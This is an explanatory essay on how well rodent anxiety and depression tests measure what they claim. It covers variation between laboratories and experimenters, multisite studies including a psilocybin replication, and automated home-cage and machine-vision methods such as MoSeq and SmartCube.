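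Avoiding open spaces is also sensible for a small animal that predators eat. Most healthy mice do it, so the behavior in a single mouse is weak evidence of anything like an anxiety disorder, just as floating is weak evidence of despair. Prut and Belzung, who reviewed drug studies in the open field, accepted this. They found that the test detected benzodiazepines and drugs that act on one type of serotonin receptor, but not several treatments for panic attacks or post-traumatic stress disorder. They concluded that it measures normal anxiety. Even that depends on what one means by the word. Many researchers use "fear" for the response to an immediate threat and "anxiety" for the response to a possible one, and they disagree about which of these an unfamiliar maze presents. (Whether rodents consciously feel either is a separate dispute.)

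Defenders of the plus maze mostly blame its uneven drug results on how laboratories use it. *Anxiety, defence and the elevated plus-maze* cites "often extreme methodological variation between laboratories" and recommends constant conditions and a minimum set of measurements. The 2021 review by Rosso and colleagues partly supports this explanation, because differences between studies accounted for most of the variation in 14 of the 17 measures. Mouse strain usually explained little of that variation, which leaves procedure, housing, sex and age as candidates. But standardization would help only if researchers knew which version of the test measures anxiety. If a laboratory adjusted the lighting until diazepam worked every time, the test might still detect only benzodiazepines.

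Some biological evidence also suggests that rodents and people handle such conflicts in similar ways. The ventral hippocampus in rodents and the corresponding part of the human brain, the anterior hippocampus, are both important for deciding between approach and avoidance. This makes it more plausible that the mazes engage something relevant to people, though the same region could be involved in an ordinary decision about risk.

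### People in the maze

Researchers have recently built versions of these tests for people, who can describe how they feel. Gencturk and Unal summarize the results. Biedermann and colleagues made a plus maze in mixed reality, which combines a virtual scene with real objects. People who were more afraid of heights avoided the open arms more, and people who enjoyed new sensations were more inclined to enter them. Trait anxiety was not related to their behavior in the maze.

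These findings support two of the rival readings. People's behavior on the open arms seems to depend partly on fear of heights and partly on thrill-seeking, and someone who is anxious in daily life may score no differently from anyone else. Rats could differ from people. Comparing the plus maze with the light-dark box, which involves no height, would be one way to find out how much of a rat's avoidance comes from the drop.

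Virtual versions of the open field have given mixed results. Walz and colleagues had people walk through a virtual city, and those with agoraphobia, or with a strong fear of the symptoms of anxiety, stayed closer to the edges than others did. Gromer and colleagues found that people generally preferred the edges of a virtual open area, but those with high trait anxiety showed no stronger preference than the rest. The two results are compatible if staying near the edge reflects a fear of particular situations rather than a generally anxious temperament. Agoraphobia often involves fear of open spaces, so people who have it would probably avoid the middle of a virtual square more than others would.

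In another human task, which set rewards against unpleasant outcomes, men who were more sensitive to anxiety approached less often. In women, approach was related instead to how strongly rewards attracted them. If the same is true of rodents, a difference between male and female mice in the plus maze would not be enough to show that one sex was more anxious, because the score might depend on different motives in each.

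## How much do the laboratory and the experimenter change the result?

Laboratories run the standard tests in different mazes, under different lights and on different strains, so they can easily get different results. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, examined how much disagreement would remain if laboratories followed the same procedure. They gave the same six tests to the same kinds of mice at the same time in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, Oregon.

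### The same mice in three laboratories

The mice came from six inbred strains (in which animals of the same sex are genetically identical), a line that lacked one type of serotonin receptor, and a cross between two of the inbred strains. *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (Crabbe, 2004) reports a total of 379 mice, or about 16 of each kind per laboratory. Every mouse explored an open field on the first day and a plus maze on the second. Over the next nine days it balanced on a rotating rod, swam to a visible platform, returned to the open field after an injection of cocaine, and chose between alcohol solution and water.

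Wahlsten built the plus mazes and water mazes and shipped them to the other two sites. All three laboratories used the same food and bedding, kept four or five mice to a cage, changed the cages on the same days and handled the mice in gloves. Testing began between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m. local time on the same day in April 1998. The researchers couldn't match the tap water, the humidity, the layout of the rooms or the people who ran the tests. The experimenter in Edmonton wore a respirator throughout because of a severe allergy to mice.

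The team also tested a common belief among researchers that the stress of shipping changes how mice behave. Mice that had arrived five weeks before testing, some after two days in transit, behaved almost the same as mice that had grown up on site.

The table shows how strongly some of the scores depended on the strain, the laboratory and the combination of the two. Each figure is the share of the variation that a factor would explain if it were the only one in the experiment, so a row need not add up to 1. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

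| Measure | Strain | Laboratory | Strain combined with laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, distance traveled | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Open field, extra distance after cocaine | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Plus maze, entries into any arm | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Swim to platform, time taken | 0.22 | – | – |
| Alcohol drunk | 0.48 | – | – |

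The laboratory column shows differences in overall averages. For example, mice of every strain spent more time on the open arms in Edmonton. That alone would not mislead a researcher who compares treated and untreated mice in one building, because both groups would shift together. The last column shows that the differences between strains also changed from site to site. According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, researchers had sometimes taken it on faith that only the overall averages would change.

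Open-arm time, the usual measure of anxiety, was the least consistent across laboratories. The laboratory explained more than twice as much of its variability as the strain did. Crabbe and colleagues wrote that strain accounted for 30 to 80 percent of the variability in every behavior, but their own figures for open-arm time and the swim to the platform are below 30 percent.

Mice lacking a serotonin receptor show how differences between laboratories could mislead a geneticist. In Portland, these mice traveled farther in the open field than normal mice of the same genetic background, so a laboratory there could have concluded that the receptor restrains activity. In Edmonton, the two groups did not differ. In the plus maze, the mutants were clearly more active only in Portland, and in Albany they tended to be less active than normal mice.

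Some of the disagreement was probably due to chance. Each laboratory tested its mice in two batches a week apart, so the researchers could check whether each site's results were repeatable. The strain averages from the two batches correlated at 0.74 to 0.97 for distance traveled. For open-arm time they correlated at only 0.26 to 0.52, so a laboratory could not closely reproduce its own ranking of the strains a week later.

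Large differences between strains were consistent across laboratories. C57BL/6J mice were very active and A/J mice inactive at all three sites, and C57BL/6J mice drank alcohol while DBA/2J mice avoided it. Crabbe later compared open-field activity results from 2002 with studies from as far back as 1953. The older strain averages predicted about 90 percent of the variation in the newer ones, which makes open-field activity at least as stable as brain weight. Plus maze results were less stable. Those from Edmonton and Portland were fairly similar in 2002, but results from a 1993 study predicted only 37 percent of the variation, because three of the seven strains had behaved very differently.

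The alcohol test may have been consistent because it took place in the mice's home cages over several days, with very little handling. But the strains also differ so much in their preference for alcohol that a small laboratory effect would be hard to detect.

### Why more mice in one laboratory do not help

When an experiment gives an unreliable answer, the obvious remedy is to use more animals. This helps with only part of the problem. The effect that a laboratory observes, such as the difference between mice on a drug and mice on saline, has three parts:

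observed effect = general effect + laboratory deviation + sampling error

The general effect is the average effect across all the laboratories that might run the experiment. The laboratory deviation is the amount by which the true effect in one laboratory differs from that average, because of its staff, its air or anything else that changes the drug's effect there. Sampling error comes from which mice happened to end up in each group. Adding mice reduces the sampling error but not the laboratory deviation.

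Suppose a drug's average effect across laboratories is 0.5 standard deviations, and the true effect in any one laboratory typically differs from that average by 0.4 (both figures are invented). With n mice in each group, the typical sampling error is about √(2 ÷ n). One laboratory's estimate will therefore typically differ from the average effect by about √(0.4² + 2 ÷ n).

| Design | Mice in total | From the laboratory | From sampling | Typical total error | How often a "95%" interval contains the general effect |
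|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 10 per group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 86% |
| One laboratory, 40 per group | 80 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 66% |
| One laboratory, 160 per group | 320 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Four laboratories, 10 per group in each | 80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 86% |

Four laboratories testing 80 mice in total have a smaller error than one laboratory testing 320. No number of mice would let the single laboratory match them, because its error cannot fall below 0.40. The last column assumes that researchers calculate the interval from sampling error alone, as they normally do. That interval narrows around the wrong value as the experiment grows, so the largest single-laboratory study overstates its precision the most. With these figures, about one laboratory in ten would have a true effect opposite in direction to the average across laboratories, and testing more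 mice there would only make researchers more confident in the wrong direction.

Repeating an experiment in the same place has the same limitation. Crabbe's laboratory in Portland had found that mice without the serotonin receptor drank much more alcohol than normal mice, and had replicated this four times. In the three-site study in 1999, none of the sites, including Portland, found this difference. The two lines of mice might have drifted apart genetically in the meantime, or new staff might have been looking after the animals.

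In response to the three-site results, *Genotype-environment interactions in mouse behavior* (2005) proposes that researchers count a difference between strains as real only if it is large compared with how much such differences vary between laboratories. This makes significant results harder to get but more likely to replicate in another laboratory. A laboratory working alone can't measure that variation, so it has to use an estimate from a study run by several laboratories.

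### Who runs the test

Crabbe and colleagues could not tell why results differed between their sites, but they suspected the experimenters. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Jeffrey Mogil's pain laboratory, where 12 people had dipped the tails of 8,034 mice into 49°C water and timed how long each mouse took to pull its tail out. Chesler, Wilson and colleagues (2002), in *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors*, used an algorithm that repeatedly split these records by whichever factor best separated quick mice from slow ones. The most important factor was who had run the test, followed by which of 40 genetic types the mouse belonged to. The season, the number of mice in the cage and the time of day also mattered.

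Old records can be misleading because people who worked in different years may also have tested different mice in different weather. The researchers therefore had two people test 192 mice from three strains on a single day, some in the morning and some in the afternoon. The experimenter, the strain and the time of day all made a difference again. In the confirmatory work, genes accounted for 27 percent of the variation, the environment for 42 percent, and combinations of the two for 18 percent. The 42 percent includes every environmental influence, so the experimenter's share was smaller.

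Pulling a tail out of hot water is a simple reflex that runs through the spinal cord. If the person holding the mouse can change even that, they can probably also change how willing a mouse is to explore an exposed platform.

It is less clear what the 12 people did differently. Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere (2002), in *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior*, found no link between the results and the experimenters' age, sex or experience. All 12 had trained under the head of the laboratory or a student he had taught. Chesler and colleagues thought some experimenters probably handled the mice in a more stressful way than others.

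Twelve people are too few to rule out an effect of sex, and Mogil's laboratory later found one. In 2014 Robert Sorge and colleagues reported that mice and rats showed less pain when a man was present than when a woman was. A T-shirt worn by a man also produced the effect, as did bedding from unfamiliar male animals. The smell caused a stress response, and stress dulls pain. Similarly, according to the laboratory's website, MOGILab, a mouse restrained in Plexiglas seems less sensitive to heat than one restrained more gently in a pocket of cloth or cardboard. The mouse in Plexiglas is also the more stressed of the two.

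The experimenter's sex can also determine whether a drug seems to work. In 2022 Polymnia Georgiou and colleagues found that ketamine reduced floating in the swim test when men gave the injections but not when women did. They traced this to corticotropin-releasing factor, a messenger that the brain releases under stress. When women injected this messenger along with the ketamine, ketamine reduced floating then too. If men give the injections in one laboratory and women in another, the two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ketamine acts like an antidepressant, even with the same dose and strain. This difference is part of the laboratory deviation because it changes the drug's effect and doesn't cancel out when researchers compare treated mice with untreated ones.

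The way people pick up mice also affects the results. Most laboratories traditionally lifted them by the tail. In 2010 Jane Hurst and Rebecca West compared this with scooping mice up in cupped hands or letting them walk into a plastic tunnel. Mice lifted by the tail avoided the handler's hand and seemed more anxious in the plus maze. In 2018 Jasmine Clarkson and colleagues found that such mice also licked a sucrose solution fewer times in each bout of drinking, as if they enjoyed it less. Ordinary handling can therefore produce two of the effects researchers look for in a model of depression or anxiety. It could also inflate the results of stress experiments, because staff usually have to pick up the stressed mice far more often than the comparison mice.

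In a study listed by the Animal Welfare Institute, rats from the top shelf of the cage rack seemed less anxious in the open field and the light-dark box than rats from the bottom shelf. A laboratory that kept its treated rats on one shelf and its untreated rats on another might mistake an effect of shelf position for an effect of the drug. Assigning cages to shelves at random would prevent this. In the same study, familiarity with the experimenter made no difference to the rats' behavior in the open field. In the plus maze, some differences between strains appeared only in rats that had been active in their cages just before the test.

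### What the experimenter expects

Experimenters also know which result they hope for. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) summarizes an experiment on the effect of experimenters' expectations that Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students heard that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six heard that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats did better from the start, while some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the starting position.

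The students with "bright" rats said afterwards that they had handled their rats more often and more gently. That would explain the result, and it fits what Hurst and West found about handling. But the students already knew how their rats had done, so they may have remembered being gentler than they were. The sample was also small. The labels applied to students rather than to individual rats, so the experiment compared six people with six others, however many rats they trained.

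Rosenthal later tested the same idea with a different task. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes how students trained rats to press a lever for a reward after hearing that the animals were "Skinner-box Bright" or "Skinner-box Dull." The rats came at random from one colony. Every group with "bright" rats got better performance from them than the groups with "dull" rats did, so the first result is less likely to have been luck.

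An experimenter's expectations could affect the animals, the record of what they did, or both. Video isolates the effect on the record, because nobody watching a recording can influence the animal in it. *A qualitative study of the barriers to using blinding* describes an experiment in which researchers scored the same video of pigs twice, slightly altered and with a different label each time, and gave identical behavior different scores. An observer deciding whether a mouse in a tank is floating or paddling weakly could make the same kind of error.

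The usual protection against experimenters' expectations is blinding, which means hiding from them which animals received which treatment. According to *Reporting animal research*, a guide to good practice in animal studies, few animal experiments have directly compared blinded with unblinded work. Reviews comparing studies with and without blinding and random assignment suggest that omitting these precautions can inflate effects by as much as 30 to 45 percent. Some of that inflation may come from other faults in the studies that omit them. Still, hardly any papers on antidepressants and the swim test report such precautions, so inflation could account for a good part of the published effects.

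Blinding doesn't remove the influence of the experimenter's smell or grip. For example, a male experimenter's scent is the same whether or not he knows which syringe holds the ketamine.

### Psilocybin in five laboratories

The five-laboratory psilocybin study mentioned earlier shows how much these influences still matter. Experiments in mice had produced conflicting results about the effects of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. The laboratories ran the same experiments at Stanford, UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley and pooled the results. In *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin’s effects on mouse behavior* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026), Lu, White and colleagues gave mice a single dose of 2 mg/kg and tested them both while the drug was active and 24 hours later. Each experiment used about 200 male and female mice across the five sites.

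Psilocybin's immediate effects replicated. The mice on the drug avoided open areas and unfamiliar objects more than usual, which researchers read as increased anxiety, but they showed less fear in tests of conditioned fear. If avoidance and conditioned fear both reflected one state of anxiety, the drug should have raised both or lowered both. Researchers who distinguish fear from anxiety can accept both results, but they would find "psilocybin makes mice anxious" too simple a summary.

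Lu and colleagues found almost no remaining effects of psilocybin after 24 hours. The drug did not consistently reduce anxiety-like or depression-like behavior, and it did not help the mice with fear extinction, in which an animal learns that a signal no longer predicts a shock. They also saw no change in how much the mice sought company or in how they learned from social rewards. They conclude that the drug's lasting effects in mice may be "more modest and inconsistent than previously suggested."

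Pooling the mice makes this negative result much more informative than one from a single laboratory. Suppose each of the five laboratories tested 40 mice and gave psilocybin to half of them. One laboratory alone would detect a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations only about one time in four. All five together would detect it about four times in five if the effect were the same everywhere, and less often if it varied between sites. The study therefore does not rule out a small lasting effect, or one that appears only under certain conditions.

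The agreement on the immediate effects shows that five laboratories can get the same result from standard tests when a drug changes behavior strongly enough, much as large strain differences were consistent across laboratories in 1999. Noise between laboratories therefore cannot fully explain the missing effects at 24 hours, unless those effects are fairly weak.

The European Animal Research Association's *Mouse study sheds light on reproducibility of psilocybin research* lists the differences blamed for the inconsistent results: the sex of the person looking after the animals, how long the mice had to get used to handling, the supplier, the size of the test enclosures and the time of day of the injection. Earlier experiments make several of these plausible. Georgiou's group showed that the experimenter's sex can change a drug's effect, and Chesler and colleagues found that the time of day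 had an influence. But comparing five laboratories that differ in at least five ways can't show which difference was responsible. To find out, a laboratory would have to vary one of them deliberately, for example by having men inject half the mice and women the other half.

The list also shows that the laboratories were less alike than those in the 1999 study, which used identical apparatus and started testing at the same hour. Stricter matching might have brought the results closer together, but it might also have produced the same result five times without showing whether it held under other conditions.

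### Were the laboratories or the tests at fault?

Some neuroscientists blame the tests. Jennifer Mitchell of the University of California, San Francisco, told The Transmitter that she loves the idea of multisite experiments but that "the behavioral models" still have to be the right ones, and she doubts that these tests reveal much about what a psychedelic does. On this view, the five laboratories' finding that psilocybin doesn't change behavior in these tests may be very reliable but have little to do with the drug's benefits in people.

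Rosemary Bagot's criticism covers both explanations. She thinks the standard tests are too crude to detect subtle changes, yet sensitive to small details such as who handles the animal, the temperature and the lighting. A test with both faults would miss a modest drug effect and also produce different results in different laboratories.

Mitchell's objection would be more convincing if a different test could detect a lasting effect of psilocybin, and one may be able to. Emma Robinson's group at the University of Bristol trained rats to dig for food in bowls of different materials. The rats learned about one material while a stress hormone or an anxiety-producing drug put them in a negative state, and they later preferred a neutral material to that one. The preference reversed when the rats received psilocybin or ketamine 24 hours before the choice. This is the kind of delayed effect that the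 five laboratories looked for and did not find. But Robinson is still validating the task, and the multisite study gives us reason to distrust a striking result from one laboratory. If the digging task were run at several sites, an effect at all of them would suggest that the standard tests are the main problem, while an effect only in Bristol would point to the laboratory.

### Standardize or vary?

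Many researchers respond to these problems by calling for stricter standardization. If every laboratory used the same strain, cages, lighting and protocol, fewer differences between laboratories could affect the results. Uniform conditions also make the animals within an experiment more alike, so a laboratory needs fewer of them to detect an effect, which benefits animal welfare and lowers costs.

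The animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel argued in 2000 that this reasoning contains a fallacy. Laboratories can't standardize everything, so conditions end up very uniform within each laboratory but different between laboratories. More uniform conditions let an experiment measure an effect more precisely, but that effect may exist only in that laboratory. In the equation above, standardization reduces the sampling error but not the laboratory deviation. Würbel proposed that researchers deliberately vary conditions within each experiment, so that an effect has to hold across several conditions to be detected.

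Crabbe has similar reservations, though he thinks standardizing the tests can help. If every laboratory used the same conditions, they might all miss a gene that has an effect only under other conditions, or spend years studying an effect that exists only under the standard ones. Laboratories would also find it hard to agree on a standard. Of the three in the 1999 study, two normally tested mice during the light part of the animals' day and the third during the dark part.

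Helene Richter, working with Würbel, tested the proposal. In 2010 her group reported that differences between strains were more consistent across repetitions when the researchers deliberately mixed mice of different ages and from differently furnished cages. The repetitions took place in one laboratory, so the result could not show whether the method would overcome differences between laboratories.

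In a larger and less encouraging trial, six laboratories each tested 64 female mice of two strains, half under uniform conditions and half with planned variation in age and cage furnishings. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* reports strong strain differences in all five tests, but some changed direction between laboratories. In the elevated zero maze, DBA/2 mice made more risk-assessing stretched postures than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and fewer in Munich, while the strains did not differ in three other laboratories. DBA/2 mice also explored a new object for much longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich. For most measures, the laboratory changed only the size of the difference. Planned variation tended to improve agreement between laboratories, but not nearly enough to offset the differences between them.

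The reversal in Giessen was just as clear in the varied groups as in the uniform ones, so its cause evidently had little to do with the mice's age or cages. Varying the conditions can only protect against an influence that the researchers vary, and they usually don't know which influence matters.

Chesler and colleagues' findings made the experimenter seem a promising thing to vary. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (2022), three laboratories compared the same two mouse strains, with either one person testing all the mice or several people sharing the work. Sharing the work did not make results more consistent across laboratories. Results differed less between people in the same laboratory than between laboratories, perhaps because people in the same laboratory shared a building, training and supply of mice. This doesn't contradict the pain study,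 whose experimenters all came from one laboratory and so could not be compared with people elsewhere.

If no single factor captures what makes laboratories differ, researchers can run the same experiment in several of them. In 2018 Bernhard Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues used 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer to simulate sharing an experiment among two to four laboratories without using more animals in total. The shared experiments were up to 42 percentage points more likely than single-laboratory ones to give an estimate whose margin of error included the overall effect. In single laboratories, larger samples made this less likely, as in the invented example earlier. None of the studies concerned behavior, but the problem may well be worse there, since the behavior of a mouse in a maze is probably more sensitive than a tumor to who is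 in the room.

The five Californian laboratories spent about two and a half years on one drug at one dose, and few groups could run a shared experiment like that for every finding. A reasonable compromise is to explore in one laboratory, under whatever conditions are convenient, and to repeat the work in others before claiming that a gene or drug changes an animal's anxiety or mood. Crabbe and colleagues recommended much the same in 1999, and also advised using several tests of the same kind of behavior, so that the claim doesn't depend on a single maze.

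## Can home-cage recording and machine vision do better?

Repeating an experiment in several laboratories can show that a result is reliable, but each mouse still spends a few minutes in a strange place while someone measures one or two things about it. Home-cage monitoring avoids this by automatically recording animals where they live, over days or weeks. Machine vision can measure much more of the behavior in a video than a person with a stopwatch can. Researchers often combine the two methods, but each solves a different problem, and some of the best results from machine vision come from mice in an ordinary open field.

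### Recording animals where they live

The simplest systems detect movement with a sensor under the cage. *Nicotinamide riboside treatment enhances stress sensitivity and modulates hematological dynamics* describes a widely used one, the Digital Ventilated Cage, whose electrical sensor runs day and night. The sensor shows how active a cage is, but not which of several mice moved.

The IntelliCage identifies each mouse by a radio tag, which antennas in the drinking corners read when the mouse comes for water. Researchers can make a corner give water only to certain mice or at certain times, so the animals can take learning tests with nobody in the room. According to *General Instructions for Using the IntelliCage with Mice*, mice can stay with their group throughout and take the tests at night, when they are active. They do need some handling at the start. In *Evaluation of quantitative muscle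 MRI and an intelligent phenotyping housing system*, researchers implanted the tags in the necks of anesthetized mice and waited two weeks before recording.

Other systems film the animals from above, using infrared light in the dark. The Jackson Laboratory, a large American supplier of research mice, developed one that estimates over 60 variables, including body mass, posture, grooming and freezing, according to The Scientist's *AI-Powered Tech Enables Continuous Lab Animal Monitoring*.

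*Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents* (Lewejohann, Stiedl and colleagues, 2026) describes several findings that a ten-minute test could easily have missed. Female mice in the fertile phase of their cycle moved up to 30 percent more than males, a difference that earlier studies based on single measurements had not detected. Mice bred to model Alzheimer's disease were still less active than normal six days after brain surgery, although their weight had barely changed. A laboratory that judged recovery by weight might therefore start testing too early and mistake the after-effects of surgery for an effect of the treatment being tested.

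Continuous recording also makes some comparisons with patients more direct. Mice with the mutation that causes myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease, rested far more than usual during their active hours, and people with the disease are often sleepy during the day. Researchers can observe rest in both species, so they can make this comparison without guessing what the mouse feels. Willner thought animals could also model some symptoms of depression, including changes in sleep, movement and appetite, and home-cage recording can track all three.

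Removing the stress of a test can also help rule out rival explanations. *Cognitive Deficits in Female GPR158 Knockout Mice Revealed by Automated Home‐Cage Testing* found that female mice lacking the GPR158 gene still had trouble with spatial learning when tested in their own group cage. The researchers concluded that the trouble was cognitive. Stress from handling and isolation is a less likely cause in that setting, though a mouse could also do badly because it was less thirsty or less active.

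### Do laboratories agree more?

The best recent evidence comes from *Embracing variability in preclinical research*, an update of the 1999 experiment by Crabbe and colleagues. Saul, Bratcher-Petersen and colleagues (2025) recorded males and females of three kinds of mice at three sites for 21 days. Individual mice varied widely from hour to hour, but averaging over seven days or more removed much of the noise and revealed large differences between the three kinds.

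In *Fostering Replicability in Preclinical Research*, Gilland (2025) reports that genotype explained over 80 percent of the variance in activity when the researchers combined the data over 24-hour periods. Genetic differences were easiest to detect early in the dark period, when mice are active and staff have usually gone home. Technical noise was greatest during working hours, when most laboratories run their tests. Short daytime studies needed far more mice to give replicable results.

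In 1999, the figure for strain and open-field distance was 60 percent, but the improvement is less impressive than it seems. Two of the three kinds of mice were C57BL/6J and A/J, which had already differed clearly in activity at all three sites in 1999, so the difference was easy to replicate. Saul and colleagues also extracted activity for whole cages, and averaging over cage mates hides some of the variation between individuals. The Jackson Laboratory sells the recording system and leads the alliance that paid for the study, which is another reason to test the system on a subtler difference.

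It is still easy to see why long recordings help. A mouse's average over several days varies for two reasons:

variance of the average = stable differences between mice + daily noise ÷ number of days

Suppose the stable differences between mice have a variance of 1 and the daily noise has a variance of 4 (invented figures), with the noise independent from day to day. The total variance of the mice's averages would be 5 after one day of recording and 1.4 after ten. The number of mice an experiment needs is proportional to this variance, so 28 mice recorded for ten days would be as informative as 100 recorded for one. But recording for more days would never bring the variance below 1 or remove the laboratory deviation described in the last section.

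In a smaller experiment, *Between and within laboratory reliability of mouse behaviour*, Strachan, Spruijt and Riedel compared home-cage recording with a standard test, the open field. They took 60 male mice of two strains from one supplier and sent half to Aberdeen and half to Utrecht. Each laboratory filmed its mice in 30 identical home cages, starting at the same hour on the same day, and later tested them in the open field. The mice in Aberdeen were more active in their home cages, but the difference between the strains was consistent across the two sites. In the open field, activity was similar across laboratories, but the strains' differences in anxiety were not.

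The researchers had expected the open field to do much worse than the home cage, but it didn't for activity. The choice of measure may therefore have mattered more than the setting. Activity was also fairly reliable in 1999, when open-arm time was not. If home-cage systems look reliable mainly because they record activity, they haven't solved the problem of measuring anxiety reliably.

The IntelliCage offers some evidence beyond activity. Its users found that strains differed in learning in the same way across laboratories, with no detectable interaction between strain and site. Site effects are still a problem for standard tests. In a 2026 multicenter study, *Laboratory conditions matter*, housing male mice individually made them move less in the open field at one site and tended to make them move more at another. Housing had no effect on distance traveled when averaged over all the sites.

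### From video to movements

Watching all 25,755 hours of video from the three-site study once would take one person more than 12 years at 40 hours a week. Laboratories that record this much video have to use software to analyze most of it.

Many machine-vision methods start with pose tracking. In DeepLabCut, a widely used program, a person marks points such as the nose, ears and base of the tail on a few hundred video frames. A neural network learns from these examples to find the same points in the remaining frames. SLEAP, a similar program, was designed to track several animals at once, so it also has to determine which points belong to which animal.

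The result is a list of coordinates, from which researchers still have to identify behaviors. In a 2026 study of mice in a plus maze, *External Globus Pallidus Arkypallidal Circuit Dynamics Gate Risk-Taking Behavior*, software tracked the animals' posture, but people marked by hand each time a mouse stretched or dipped its head over the edge. Other laboratories train a second program on examples that people have labeled. Lewejohann and colleagues describe a comparison of two such systems with human scoring of grooming. DeepLabCut combined with a classifier called SimBA matched human scoring well on how long mice groomed, but not on when bouts began and ended. An older program, HomeCageScan, overestimated grooming in mice that groomed little, so if a drug reduced grooming, the reduction would look smaller than it was.

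Sandeep Robert Datta's laboratory at Harvard developed motion sequencing, or MoSeq, to find behaviors that nobody has defined in advance. A depth camera above the arena measures the height of each visible point on the mouse's body. Software cuts the mouse out of each frame and rotates it to face the same way, leaving an image of 80 × 80 pixels, or 6,400 numbers. *Towards Preclinical Validation of Arbaclofen (R-baclofen) Treatment for 16p11.2 Deletion Syndrome* describes how MoSeq reduces these numbers with principal component analysis, which finds patterns of pixels that change together. Ten of these patterns capture about 90 percent of the variation, so ten scores can describe the mouse's posture in each frame.

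A statistical model then divides the sequence of postures into short, recurring movements, which Datta's group calls syllables. Each syllable has its own rule for how one posture leads to the next. In simplified form:

next posture = A × current posture + b + random variation

Here "posture" means the ten scores, and each syllable has its own A and b, which are sets of numbers. One syllable's rule might describe a mouse starting to rear, and another's might describe a left turn. When the current rule stops predicting the mouse's movements well, the model switches to a different syllable.

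The model also learns a table of the probabilities that one syllable will follow another. After a pause, for example, a mouse might turn 50 percent of the time, rear 30 percent and run 20 percent (these figures are invented). The table helps the model classify ambiguous movements, because some syllables rarely follow others. The fitting procedure estimates the rules, the boundaries between syllables and the table together, to find a combination that makes the recorded movements probable.

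Researchers still choose a setting that controls how readily the model switches between syllables, which affects how long the syllables last. They also have to watch examples to find out what each syllable is. In *Vagal sensory neurons mediate the Bezold–Jarisch reflex and induce syncope*, researchers did this and found that six syllables came from a cable blocking the camera's view of the mouse. The camera also misses much of what a mouse does, because from above it records only the top two-thirds of the body (*Understanding the composition of behavior*).

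### Telling drugs apart

In 2020 Datta's laboratory tested whether syllables carry more information than the usual measures. The researchers gave each of 673 mice a single dose of saline or one of 15 psychiatric or stimulant drugs, then filmed it for 20 minutes in a circular open field. They used a classifier to identify which drug a mouse had received, based on how often it used each of 90 syllables, which lasted about 0.4 seconds on average.

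The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Suppose 60 mice had diazepam, and the classifier labels 50 mice as having had it, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 and its recall is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.55.

| Information given to the classifier | F1 for identifying the drug |
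|---|---|
| Distance from the center of the arena | 0.14 |
| Speed | 0.18 |
| Position, speed, body length and height | 0.40 |
| The same four measures, divided into syllables | 0.49 |
| Syllables from the full depth video | 0.62 |
| Syllables, with the drug labels shuffled | 0.05 |

Distance from the center, in the first row, hardly distinguished the drugs, even though it is close to what researchers usually take from the open field as a measure of anxiety. Syllables did much better, but the classifier still made many mistakes with them, and it did worse when it also had to identify the dose. For the broader task of naming the class of drug, such as stimulant or SSRI, syllables scored 0.65 and the usual measures 0.42.

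MoSeq also separated two effects that older tests often confuse. The antipsychotics haloperidol and clozapine both make mice move less, but haloperidol causes the frozen postures of catalepsy, while clozapine mainly sedates. Measuring only distance traveled would give the same result for both drugs. The classifier could distinguish them even when it compared mice that moved at similar speeds.

Drugs from different classes sometimes produced similar behavior, for different reasons. The antidepressant bupropion had effects like those of the stimulant methylphenidate, and doctors prescribe both for some of the same conditions. But the antipsychotic chlorpromazine had effects like those of the anxiolytic alprazolam, probably because both cause drowsiness. If a new compound had a behavioral profile like alprazolam's, the resemblance alone would not show whether it treats anxiety or is only a sedative.

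The group then used the method on mice with a mutation linked to autism. These mice are hyperactive, and they used 16 syllables more or less often than normal mice did. Risperidone, which doctors give to some autistic patients for hyperactivity and aggression, returned seven of the 16 to normal and partly corrected seven more. It also changed many syllables that the mutation had not affected. Sulpiride corrected about as many syllables and changed fewer of the others. Speed alone showed only that both drugs calmed the mice. The more detailed result could help a laboratory choose between the drugs, but it doesn't show that either would help an autistic person with anything beyond hyperactivity.

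Keypoint-MoSeq, a version published in 2024, extends the method to ordinary cameras by using the body points that programs like DeepLabCut track. Tracked points jitter even when a mouse keeps still, and the original model could register the jitter as a change of syllable, so the new one estimates the tracking error separately. The depth-camera version is still in use. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* applied it to mice exploring an arena with and without an object, and found that 58 syllables accounted for 90 percent of the video.

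### SmartCube and ulotaront

A better description of mouse behavior is useful to psychiatry only if it helps predict something about people. The most advanced test of this so far is ulotaront, an experimental schizophrenia drug that *Novel Compounds in the Treatment of Schizophrenia* describes as a product of SmartCube technology.

SmartCube, built by PsychoGenics, is an automated chamber that presents a mouse with a series of challenges while cameras and sensors record its reactions. Software compares the resulting profile with a library of profiles from drugs that doctors already use. PsychoGenics and the drug company Sunovion looked for compounds that made mice behave as they do on antipsychotics but did not block the dopamine D2 receptor, the target of nearly all existing antipsychotics. Ulotaront met both conditions. Researchers established only later that it acts mainly by activating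 the receptor TAAR1 and one of the serotonin receptors.

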